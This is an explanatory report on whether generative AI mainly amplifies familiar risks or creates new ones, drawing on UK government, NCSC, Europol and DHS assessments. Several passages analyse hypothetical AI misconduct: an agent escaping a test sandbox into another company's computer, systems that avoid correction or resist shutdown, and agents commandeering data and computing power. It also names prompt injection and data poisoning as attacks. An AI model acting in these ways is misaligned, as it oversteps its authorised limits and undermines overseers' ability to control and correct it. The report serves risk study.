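# Does generative AI mainly amplify existing risks or create new ones? Speed and scale of threats in government risk assessments

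## What counts as amplifying a risk and what counts as a new one

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new content, such as text, computer code, images, audio or video, usually in response to a typed request. ChatGPT brought it to a mass public in late 2022, and within a year governments were publishing assessments of its possible effects on public safety. The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

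Whether they were right depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "amplify" and "new" mean, and they defined neither word. "Amplify" is easier to define. It means that an existing kind of harm becomes more frequent, faster, wider in reach, more often successful or more damaging. "New" is harder. Someone who takes it to mean an injury that nobody has suffered before will find few examples in a year's crime figures, while someone who counts every crime now open to people who could not previously commit it may find many in the same figures.

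### The terms

The UK assessors defined generative AI as "AI systems that can create new content". They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a frontier model can lose that status as newer models appear. The two categories only partly overlap. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper to which the assessment was an annex, left out DALL·E 3, a generative model that produces images, because it could not do enough different things.

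The discussion paper defines an AI agent as an autonomous AI system that performs many steps in sequence to complete a high-level task, sometimes browsing the internet, sending emails or instructing physical equipment. Programmers build one by wrapping a model in a second program, called a scaffold, which prompts the model to write a plan, has it execute the plan step by step, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. In late 2023 these agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, but its agents also adapt to uncertain outcomes and delegate work to other agents, with little to no human oversight. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, the forum in which UK regulators coordinate on digital matters, contrasts agents with ordinary generative AI. A standard system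 answers a query, whereas an agent can carry out actions that affect other software, people or the physical world. Most kinds of harm from a chatbot can follow only after somebody does something with its answer, and an agent removes that step.

The UK assessment defines "risk" as a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts, and "threat" as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Every threat is therefore a risk, but a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose is a risk and not a threat, because no one intended the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk more precisely, as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which gives an analyst two things to estimate.

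The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a system or process that an attacker may exploit. The UK's 2023 assessment refers to a new "attack surface" without explaining the phrase. The *attack surface* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In a house, the attack surface is all the doors and windows, and a vulnerability is one with a broken lock. A bank that connects an AI assistant to its customer records adds to its attack surface. An attacker might then insert hostile instructions into material the assistant reads to hijack its output (prompt injection), or might have corrupted the training data beforehand (data poisoning).

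### Harm as a product of four factors

A simple formula helps to pin down what amplification does. Expected yearly harm from one type of attack is

$$H = A \times N \times p \times L$$

where $A$ is the number of actors who attempt it, $N$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ the average loss per success.

In an invented example, 1,000 fraudsters each make 50 attempts a year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim £10,000. That makes 50,000 attempts, 50 successes and £500,000 of losses a year. If an AI tool increases the number of fraudsters to 1,500, lets each make four times as many attempts, and doubles the success rate, there will be 300,000 attempts, 600 successes and £6 million of losses a year. Losses rise twelvefold (1.5 × 4 × 2), although no single factor rises more than fourfold. The kind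 of harm is not new, because each victim still loses £10,000 to a fraudster.

"Scale" in the government assessments mostly refers to the first two factors and the number of victims. "Speed" refers to how quickly someone can prepare an attack, carry it out and spread it. Faster preparation allows more attempts per year, and it can also raise the success rate because defenders have less time to respond. The NCSC noted in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

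The averages in the formula can mislead, since the 500 fraudsters who joined because of the tool are probably worse at fraud than the original 1,000. If the newcomers succeed in only 0.05% of attempts while the original group reaches 0.2%, there are 450 successes instead of 600 and the loss is £4.5 million. It is safer to calculate each group separately and add the results. Doing so also shows any change in who can commit the fraud, which the twelvefold multiplier hides. If the 500 newcomers could not have carried out this fraud without the tool, their success rate rose from zero, and no multiplier can express that increase. An insurer looking at total claims would see only a rise from last year, while a police force that tracks who can commit the crime would also see 500 newly capable people.

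Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied these four factors to nine types of cyberattack. They estimated the yearly economic damage from each type, first with negligible use of AI and then with attackers using the AI systems of the time. Estimated damage was higher with AI for seven of the nine types, and no single factor was the most important across all of them. The estimates are uncertain. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one attack type, while language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The nine human experts also disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the exercise can help two people who disagree about a total find out which factor they disagree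 about.

Some of any rise calculated this way might have happened without AI, through cheaper crime kits or more people banking online. Analysts use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A fair estimate of it also allows for the defences people put up in response. If better call screening halved the success rate in the invented example, the £6 million would fall to £3 million. $L$ is also easiest to fill in with money, so grief, humiliation and loss of trust fit badly into it. An average is also a poor guide to an attack that usually costs nothing but very occasionally shuts down a hospital.

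### Four senses of "new"

In the strictest sense, a risk is new when it causes a kind of harm that people have not suffered before. The UK government's discussion paper lists the emotional distress caused by fake kidnapping or sextortion scams under novel harms, but even this example is arguable because hoax kidnappings by telephone are older than convincing voice cloning.

A risk can be new because the method is new. Prompt injection is an example, since nobody could hijack a language model's output before organisations began using language models, even if the result is ordinary data theft. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets this kind of risk apart by distinguishing malicious use, in which someone uses AI to do harm, from malicious abuse, in which someone exploits the AI system itself.

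The *source* of a risk can be new, as when an AI system causes harm that no human intended. The four-factor formula assumes an actor with a purpose, so it needs adapting for this case. Deployed agents can replace actors, tasks per agent can replace attempts, and $p$ can be the chance that a task goes wrong in a harmful way.

Finally, the *people* can be new, when AI enables someone to cause a known harm, by a known method, that they could not cause before. Uplift is the usual term for the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over the tools they would otherwise use. Many writers would not call this a new risk. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) sorted the likely effects of AI into the expansion of existing threats, the introduction of new threats and a change in the typical character of threats. They counted a larger set of capable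 attackers as expansion.

Three cases show how much depends on the sense.

| Case | New harm? | New method? | New source? | New people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | No, the victim loses money | Arguably | No, a fraudster intends it | Possibly |
| A novice's intrusion into a company network | No | Usually not | No, the novice intends it | Yes, if other tools would not have sufficed |
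| An AI agent that leaves its test environment | Usually not | Not necessarily | Yes | Does not apply |

In cloned-voice fraud, a criminal synthesizes the voice of a relative or manager and phones to ask for an urgent payment. Impersonation is old, but few impostors could reproduce a particular person's voice on demand. Experts classify this case differently. Brundage and colleagues listed impersonation by speech synthesis among "novel attacks". The UK government's 2023 assessment lists voice cloning among crimes that AI would make more frequent and more sophisticated. The discussion paper counts the impersonation of trusted voices as an improvement to existing techniques, but treats fake kidnappings as a novel harm. These sources can disagree without any of them having a fact wrong. A bank deciding whether to keep accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity should care about the method,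 and the method looks new enough to require a different check.

Suppose someone with no technical training follows an AI system's instructions to break into a company's network through an unpatched flaw, then demands a ransom. The technique and the victim's experience are familiar, and only the intruder's lack of skill is unusual. The NCSC expected AI to give uplift to novice criminals "from a low base", while also expecting it to enhance existing techniques rather than create novel ways in. These expectations are compatible because AI can help new people use existing methods. Whether the novice is newly able depends on what they could have done without AI. Someone who could have rented a ready-made attack kit for a small fee gained convenience from the AI system, but not much ability.

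In the third case, engineers test an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can affect, but the agent leaves the sandbox during its task and enters a computer belonging to a company with no part in the test. It may use a stolen password, and both that method and the harm, unauthorised access, are familiar. But nobody intended the intrusion, so under the UK's 2023 definitions it is a risk and not a "threat". Computer worms have long spread without a person directing each move, but a programmer wrote the procedure that a worm follows, whereas an agent's operators may have specified only the goal. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's Security Service (MI5), described this kind of source in October 2025 when, as the House of Lords Library records, he spoke of future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Loss of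 control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and people cannot readily stop or correct it, so an agent that leaves a sandbox but is noticed and switched off within minutes does not qualify. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

### The probability yardstick

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood in a fixed set of phrases, which the 2023 assessment uses throughout. Defence Intelligence (2023), which serves the Ministry of Defence, devised the first version of the scale in the early 2000s, and the whole UK assessment community now uses an updated version. The bands below follow the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

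| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The bands are separated by gaps of about five percentage points, so neither 7% nor 52% has a phrase. The gaps are deliberate because, as Defence Intelligence explains, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Analysts prefer phrases to figures for much the same reason, since most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data. The bands are needed because readers would otherwise attach different numbers to a word like "unlikely". In this scheme, "unlikely" is weaker than in everyday speech. If analysts call twelve separate events unlikely and their judgement is sound,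 three or four of them should happen.

Because a probability phrase does not show how good the evidence behind it is, analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. This rating reflects the information available, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. The 2023 assessment uses probability phrases but gives no confidence ratings.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), published after that assessment, call for a judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. (PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also oversees the yardstick.) The 2023 headline judgement has a timeframe but no verbal probability from the yardstick. "More likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" only compares two probabilities, so it would hold whether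 they were 95% and 90% or 30% and 5%. The two outcomes are also compatible, since the same technology can both amplify existing risks and create new ones.

Another sentence in the same summary does use the scale: the spread of generative AI will "almost certainly" enable less sophisticated actors to carry out "previously unattainable attacks", which means a probability of 95% or more. That is a forecast of something new in the fourth sense of the word. The assessors could hold both views consistently only if they did not count people gaining the ability to do an old harm as a wholly new risk.

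## What the UK and other governments concluded in 2023

The sentence about amplified and wholly new risks comes from one of three papers that the UK government published on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on AI the next day. In the government's press release for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the UK the first country to formally summarise the risks of AI. Other public bodies had already covered parts of the subject. Europol, the European Union's police agency, issued a report on ChatGPT in March 2023, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) discussed AI in its annual threat assessment in September. The UK government, Europol and DHS largely agreed that AI would make familiar harms worse, but they differed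 widely on how far it might also create new ones.

### Three papers with different standing

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper by UK government officials, argues for more research into AI risk. Eight outside experts, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on the paper, but it represents neither their views nor government policy. It groups risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

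*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the UK's Government Office for Science, is marked "Not a statement of government policy" under its title. Between April and September 2023, the office's staff consulted more than 50 experts from universities, government and industry, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff noted that many of those who claimed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) was imminent had a commercial interest in it. The experts' estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never.

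The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, published as Annex B to another paper, is only six pages long. It draws on research, expert views, open sources and intelligence assessments but cites none of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given forecast comes from secret reporting or a published paper. The main paper includes a disclaimer about government policy, but Annex B does not.

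Agreement among the three papers is weak evidence for their conclusions because officials reused text. For instance, the discussion paper and Annex B share the phrase "faster paced, more effective and larger scale cyber intrusion" and have nearly identical sentences about lower barriers for unskilled attackers, so they represent a single government judgement on those points.

The judgements in the web version of Annex B read the same as in the 2023 PDF, although the page is marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The update log on the UK government's publication page records only one change on that date, the addition of Annex C, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024). Annex C is dated January 2024 internally, but an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, gives its publication date as 28 April 2025. The web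 version of Annex B also adds written descriptions of the figures and, apparently by mistake, prints the item on cyber-attacks twice. Its forecast covers 18 months, which, counted from publication, ended three days before the "update", so anyone who takes the page for a 2025 assessment will misread predictions as findings.

### Why the assessors expected more speed and scale

Annex B looks only 18 months ahead because progress was fast, experts could not agree on how to measure it, and the models could do so many different things. It covers terrorists who ask a chatbot about nerve agents but excludes military uses of AI, such as choosing targets. It also omits loss of control, which has its own section in the discussion paper. These limits favour the finding that AI amplifies existing risks. Criminals can easily use a new tool for existing crimes within 18 months, while military systems and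 loss of control are two of the likelier sources of new kinds of risk.

The argument that generative AI would increase the scale of threats starts with how quickly people adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and 55 for Spotify. The UK government's assessors thought criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population, with a few innovative groups adopting it sooner. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would spread the technology further, and some of them lacked effective safeguards. More people could therefore attempt attacks, and each person could attempt more of them.

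Annex B divides the risks into three overlapping domains: digital, political and societal, and physical. The case for more speed and scale is clearest in the digital domain. Phishing messages trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Attackers used to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and sending a careful message to a few. A language model can write a careful message to each of the thousands. That increases both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, which are two of the four factors in expected harm. Models can also reproduce malicious code quickly. The discussion paper adds that AI systems will be able to act faster than people, so defences that rely on a person noticing and responding to an attack will work less well.

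The assessors thought full automation of computer hacking unlikely by 2025, and experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection were much less mature than phishing. They expected generative AI to improve digital defences too, but did not estimate the net effect. The UK government's discussion paper described the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain. It said defence might lag in the short term because finding and repairing flaws with AI could require much more capable models than existed at the time. The evidence for faster and larger-scale attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater losses.

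In the political and societal domain, generative AI can cheaply produce false news stories, fake images and messages aimed at particular individuals in quantities that no human staff could match. Officials cited an experiment from the paper that introduced GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which people identified text written by the larger models only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But they also observed that disinformation written by people was already cheap. If a propagandist's main difficulty is getting anyone to read the material, halving the cost of writing it will not change much. The assessors also worried about loss of trust. They thought synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and people who know that any video might be fake may stop believing genuine ones, even if no particular fake persuades anybody.

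Physical risks would likely rise as organisations built generative AI into more machinery and infrastructure, because more systems would depend on a model that could fail or be attacked. That would widen exposure, but it has little to do with the speed of any one attack. On weapons, the assessors thought a model could assemble scattered knowledge about chemical, biological or radiological attacks. The attacker would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Those barriers had been falling, and generative AI could make them fall faster, but the assessors judged that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks. The forecast of a sharp increase in speed and scale therefore rests almost entirely on the digital and political domains.

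The ranking of the domains is ambiguous, which matters to a minister dividing a budget between digital and political risks. The assessors ranked digital risks highest to 2025 for both likelihood and impact, but in the same paragraph they expected political and societal risks to become as significant over the same period. They may have meant that digital risks would lead for most of the 18 months and that political risks would catch up by the end.

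The likelihood phrases in Annex B show how firmly its assessors held each view.

| Forecast to 2025 | Likelihood phrase |
|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certainly |
| Criminal use makes fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely |
| Physical security risks rise | Likely |
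| Generative AI speeds up related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial models | Highly unlikely |
| The speed and scale of some threats increase sharply | None ("will") |
| Criminals use generative AI to create novel malware | None ("less likely") |
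| Generative AI amplifies existing risks, as against creating wholly new ones | None ("more likely") |

The last three rows are the hardest to check. The assessors gave no figure for a "sharp" increase and did not name the threats that would increase, so readers could disagree about whether a doubling of phishing attempts would count. The forecasts about novel malware and wholly new risks give only relative likelihoods. "Less likely" presumably means less likely than the scams and fraud in the sentence before it, so it could still describe something quite likely.

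### What the headline leaves out

The summary of Annex B describes AI as more likely to amplify risks than to create "wholly new ones", but paragraph 8, in the body of the paper, has only "new ones". Paragraph 8 makes the stronger claim, because some new risks, such as prompt injection, are not wholly new. If AI is more likely to amplify risks than to create new ones, it must also be more likely to amplify risks than to create wholly new ones, but the reverse does not follow.

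Paragraph 8 also contains a forecast that generative AI will "introduce some vulnerabilities", which the corresponding sentence in the summary omits. Further on, the UK government's assessors described a "new attack surface" in critical functions and infrastructure. They listed data poisoning, prompt injection, model inversion (extracting sensitive training data from a model), perturbation (causing a model to misclassify information) and attacks on computing power. In the discussion paper, officials wrote that such weaknesses would require "new and bespoke cybersecurity responses". A security manager who had read only the headline might reasonably buy more of the defences the company already had, and would then have no defence against prompt injection.

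The assessors were also almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, which makes the comparison harder to defend. If they expected at least one of these threats to be wholly new, then they considered a wholly new risk almost certain too, and the headline compares two near-certainties. They may have meant only unexpected versions of known threats, such as an unforeseen type of fraud. But elsewhere in Annex B they expected some unanticipated risks to result from the unpredictability of AI systems themselves, and these sound more like a new source of risk than a new type of fraud.

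Many readers probably take the headline to mean that most of the extra harm by 2025 would come from familiar crimes and accidents, and only a little from anything new. That would be a more useful claim, and it fits the rest of Annex B well. But it would require some way of adding up harms as different as a stolen pension and a distrusted election, which Annex B does not have. The press release summarising Annex B avoids this problem by leaving out the comparison, stating only that generative AI would strengthen the people behind threats and make attacks more effective.

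In the discussion paper, officials were more willing to describe threats as new. They wrote, in the present tense, that AI systems "create new attack techniques", and gave the example of malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim, making it harder for antivirus software to catch. This is hard to reconcile with the judgement in Annex B, published the same day, that experiments in evading detection were far from mature. Perhaps the discussion paper describes what researchers had shown to be possible, while Annex B describes what criminals could rely on. Officials also wrote in the discussion paper that the models of 2023 gave cyber-attackers only limited help, because they often invented facts or gave unhelpful answers. On biological and chemical weapons, they wrote that it remained unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, since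 studies had not yet controlled for this.

### Annex A and the risks beyond 2025

The Government Office for Science looked further ahead, to 2030, but started from a similar view. According to paragraph 77 of the UK government's Annex A, future risks "will include" those of 2023, with potentially larger impact and scale. The examples are mass disinformation, cyber-attacks, fraud and easier access to harmful information, and the next paragraph adds discrimination and economic disruption. "Include" is looser than "more likely" because it allows for other risks without ranking them.

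In paragraph 84, the office called those other risks "highly uncertain", for a reason that does not appear in Annex B. A new capability creates a novel risk only if the strategies for managing it also fail. If, hypothetically, there were a 40% chance of models gaining a dangerous ability by a certain year and a 25% chance that safeguards would then fail, the chance of harm by that route would be 10%. Safeguards also have to fail before a phishing email does any damage, but email companies have years of data on how often their filters fail, and nobody has such data for an ability that does not exist yet. Novel risks may therefore be no less likely than familiar ones and still be much harder to quantify.

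The staff then sorted future risks into eight categories, of which only one, new capabilities for a malicious actor, corresponds directly to a "threat" in Annex B's sense. The rest are:

- misapplication by someone who means no harm
- poor performance of a model at its intended task
- unintended results when AI systems interact with one another
- effects that arise from interaction with society, politics and the economy
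- loss of human control over an autonomous model
- overreliance that people cannot later undo
- public concern that prevents people from gaining the benefits

Annex B briefly covers some of these under "insecure use and misuse", but most of it is about attackers, which accounts for much of the difference between the annexes. Criminals' aims have mostly stayed the same, so an assessment that concentrates on them will tend to find existing harms done faster. An accident caused by two AI systems interacting does not fit that pattern as easily.

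On existential risk, the staff found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled. For this to happen, they wrote, a model would need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and the ability to manipulate them while defeating safeguards. In one proposed route, a self-improving system pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction. In another, many key systems come to rely on a single company's model and then fail together. In a third, people hand over control bit by bit until they depend irreversibly on systems they do not understand.

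The staff could not rule out that AI could pose an existential threat, but this does not indicate how probable the threat is. They reported in the executive summary that many experts considered it "highly unlikely". On the probability yardstick used in Annex B, that phrase means a chance of 10% to 20%. The summary surely did not mean a probability that high, since paragraph 87 uses "very low likelihood" and "few plausible routes" for the same view. Other experts doubted whether anyone could test claims about hypothetical capabilities at all, and worried that the subject would draw attention away from more certain harms.

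The staff concluded that if many future risks are more severe versions of present ones, spending on today's risks is good preparation for some of tomorrow's, and neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable distant ones would be inefficient. This argument applies only to future risks that resemble present ones. Better fraud detection, for example, will help against more convincing fraud but not against a model that resists being switched off.

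Annex A also contains five scenarios for 2030, which the staff built from uncertainties about capability, ownership and access, safety, use and geopolitics. In "AI 'Wild West'", AI amplifies existing threats. Moderately capable systems are widespread, criminals clone voices and faces, and the authorities cannot keep up with the volume of fraud. "Unpredictable advanced AI" involves a new source of harm, because open-source developers combine several systems into autonomous agents, some of which commandeer data and computing power to reach their goals and cause damage their users did not want. The other three scenarios feature mass automation of jobs, a system that its maker presents as artificial general intelligence, and a disappointing technology that never gets far beyond its 2023 abilities. The staff offered all five as plausible futures to plan against and gave them no probabilities.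 They deliberately left out largely benign futures, so the bleakness of the scenarios is not evidence that bad outcomes are likely. The Government Office for Science has since replaced the scenarios, explaining in *AI Scenarios 2030* that the AI landscape had "changed profoundly" since 2023.

The UK government's discussion paper goes into more detail on loss of control and describes two ways it could happen. People might gradually hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly. Or the systems themselves might act to increase their influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals that emerged by accident in training. The paper reports early signs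 of the capability in manipulation and hacking, but says that no system of the time could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided. It calls the likelihood of the whole scenario controversial but still includes it alongside fraud and disinformation, which the headline of Annex B does not indicate.

### Europol, Homeland Security and the summit

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) draws on workshops held by the agency's Innovation Lab, where Europol specialists explored how criminals might abuse large language models and how investigators might use them. According to *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, a summary in the law journal eucrim, participants presented ChatGPT with potentially criminal cases and observed how it behaved. The version they tested ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. The report is therefore direct evidence of what one chatbot would do in early 2023, not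 of how criminals were using it. The specialists thought automated code generation was particularly useful to criminals with little or no programming knowledge, and they expected GPT-4 to help such people more effectively. Seven months later, UK assessors made a similar forecast about unskilled attackers.

In the United States, AI was a small part of a much wider survey by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (DHS, 2023), which the department's intelligence office released on 14 September (Benjamin, 2023, *Department of Homeland Security Releases 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment*), covers terrorism, drugs, migration, infrastructure and economic threats over the following year. DHS analysts said that technological advances, like climate change and natural disasters, could "compound" many of these threats. They judged that accessible AI tools "likely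 will bolster our adversaries' tactics" and expected larger, faster, more efficient and more evasive cyber-attacks. The UK published the same finding on speed and scale six weeks later.

The American analysts also gave examples, which Annex B lacks. In April 2023 a news site under Chinese government control used a generative AI platform to push a false claim that the United States was running a biological weapons laboratory in Kazakhstan. The claim had already circulated, so AI helped to spread an existing falsehood. In June a social media account belonging to RT, the Russian broadcaster, shared an AI-generated video disparaging the US president and other Western leaders. These examples show that states had adopted the tools, but not that the tools made propaganda more effective, because neither includes any measure of how many people saw the material or believed it.

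DHS also saw some potential for new risks. It wrote that the growing connection between AI and scientific research, especially in biotechnology, raised the potential for "deliberate and incidental creation of novel chemical compounds" that could endanger public health. "Incidental" creation covers dangerous substances that nobody set out to make. DHS thought deliberate use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats against the United States would probably remain limited. In the trade press, CyberScoop's *DHS warns of malicious AI use against critical infrastructure* focused instead on the warning that state-backed hackers were adapting AI to develop malware for large-scale attacks.

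At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes as a joint agreement to work towards the safe development of frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit 2023* also includes the chairs' summaries of the first day's eight roundtables, which the UK published as chair of the summit and not as government policy. The loss-of-control group described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the physical world. It expected future models to improve in all these respects.

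The same group's sentence on existential risk matches the one in Annex A's executive summary almost word for word, including the phrase "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The match shows that the chair, Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, found the wording acceptable, but it is hardly independent support for the claim. The group on AI's integration into society used "existential" in a different sense, to describe a threat that known frontier AI already posed to democracy, human rights and equality.

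The misuse group concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. A week earlier, the UK assessors had called it almost certain that generative AI would enable such people to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. The conclusions differ partly because the group was describing existing models, while the assessors were forecasting to 2025. The group was also judging how much the models help, and the assessors how likely that help is to make a difference to somebody. Among a large number of would-be attackers, some will only just lack the necessary skill, and slight help is enough for them.

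## The view that AI mainly strengthens familiar threats

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has held to a version of the 2023 judgement ever since. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, restated it on 3 November 2026 when he launched the NCSC's annual review. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026), he said that AI had not created new ways to attack, but that attackers could find and exploit, at a scale and pace "once unimaginable", vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long. Horne also saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, so people who hold this view may expect much more harm. They differ from others over what form the harm will take, and therefore over what to spend money on.

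### From old goals to old defences

The argument starts from the claim that language models don't change what attackers want. Spies still want secrets, criminals want money and hostile states want leverage over their rivals. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. If "unlikely" has its probability yardstick meaning of 25% to 35%, that leaves more doubt about goals than the argument seems to allow.

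An attacker with an old goal also has little reason to invent a new way in. A company with an unpatched server, or an employee who reuses passwords, is already open to attack. AI makes it easier to look for such weaknesses. Criminals who can check more companies will find more of these weaknesses, but they will still be getting in through familiar ones.

Attackers also need things that a model cannot easily supply. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, lists expertise, equipment, time and money as crucial to the more advanced uses of AI in hacking. Outside hacking, the obstacles are often physical. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) pointed to the "significant technical leap" between prompting a chatbot and synthesising lethal materials, which they thought limited the chatbot's value to people with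 little skill. On terrorist recruitment, they did not expect the models of 2023 to replicate the human element of radicalisation soon, even though a chatbot is always available and can keep a conversation going indefinitely.

If all this is right, defenders can keep using the measures they already have. The chance that an attempt succeeds is one of the four factors in the formula for expected harm. A software update that closes a flaw reduces that chance to zero for attacks through that flaw, however many there are. But many defences only lower the chance. Suppose that training a company's staff to recognise phishing cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.2%, and AI then lets criminals send ten times as many messages. The company will suffer twice as many successful attacks as before the training.

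The argument is therefore much stronger for defences that remove a weakness than for defences that rely on people being careful. The NCSC's advice is consistent with this. In 2024 it said that generative AI would make it difficult for everyone, whatever their understanding of security, to tell whether an email or a request to reset a password was genuine. A user who has a passkey instead of a password has no password to type into a fake website. The NCSC now promotes passkeys, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association.

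The fullest early statement of this view outside government came from Janjeva and colleagues at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In December 2023, after interviewing more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society, they concluded that in most cases generative AI amplifies risks that society already had. Fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material all predate the technology, but it increases their speed and scale, so they may harm a larger share of the population. The team hoped this view would dampen "unwarranted hysteria" and direct attention to the areas where AI makes the most difference.

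They also explained why criminals might benefit from unreliable models sooner than the authorities would. If a model produces faulty malware or an unconvincing fake, the attacker loses very little and can try again, whereas a similar error by a defender could lead to a serious breach.

The CETaS team was unsure, however, whether generative AI would enable new types of cyberattack unknown even to the best attackers, and called this possibility the most significant longer-term concern for national security. They also wanted officials to stop concentrating only on adversaries, because an organisation that adopts an unsuitable AI system for fear of missing out can do unintended damage. The study is good evidence that the amplification view was common among informed people in 2023, but weaker evidence that they were right, since they were mostly forecasting.

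### The NCSC's forecasts from 2024 to 2026

The NCSC published two full assessments before its 2026 review, in January 2024 and May 2025. It published a third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside the review, covering the period to 2028. The table gives the main judgements from the first two assessments and the review. The review's wording is as Constantin (2026) reported it in *NCSC annual review*.

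| Published | Judgement | Likelihood phrase |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | Almost certainly |
| January 2024 | The threat to 2025 comes from improved versions of existing techniques | None ("comes from") |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources manage the more sophisticated uses | Highly likely |
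| January 2024 | More advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely |
| May 2025 | AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly |
| May 2025 | Volume and impact rise through existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors" | Highly likely |
| May 2025 | AI helps skilled attackers to find and exploit flaws that have no fix yet | Highly likely |
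| May 2025 | Attackers exploit the AI systems that organisations install | Almost certainly |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |

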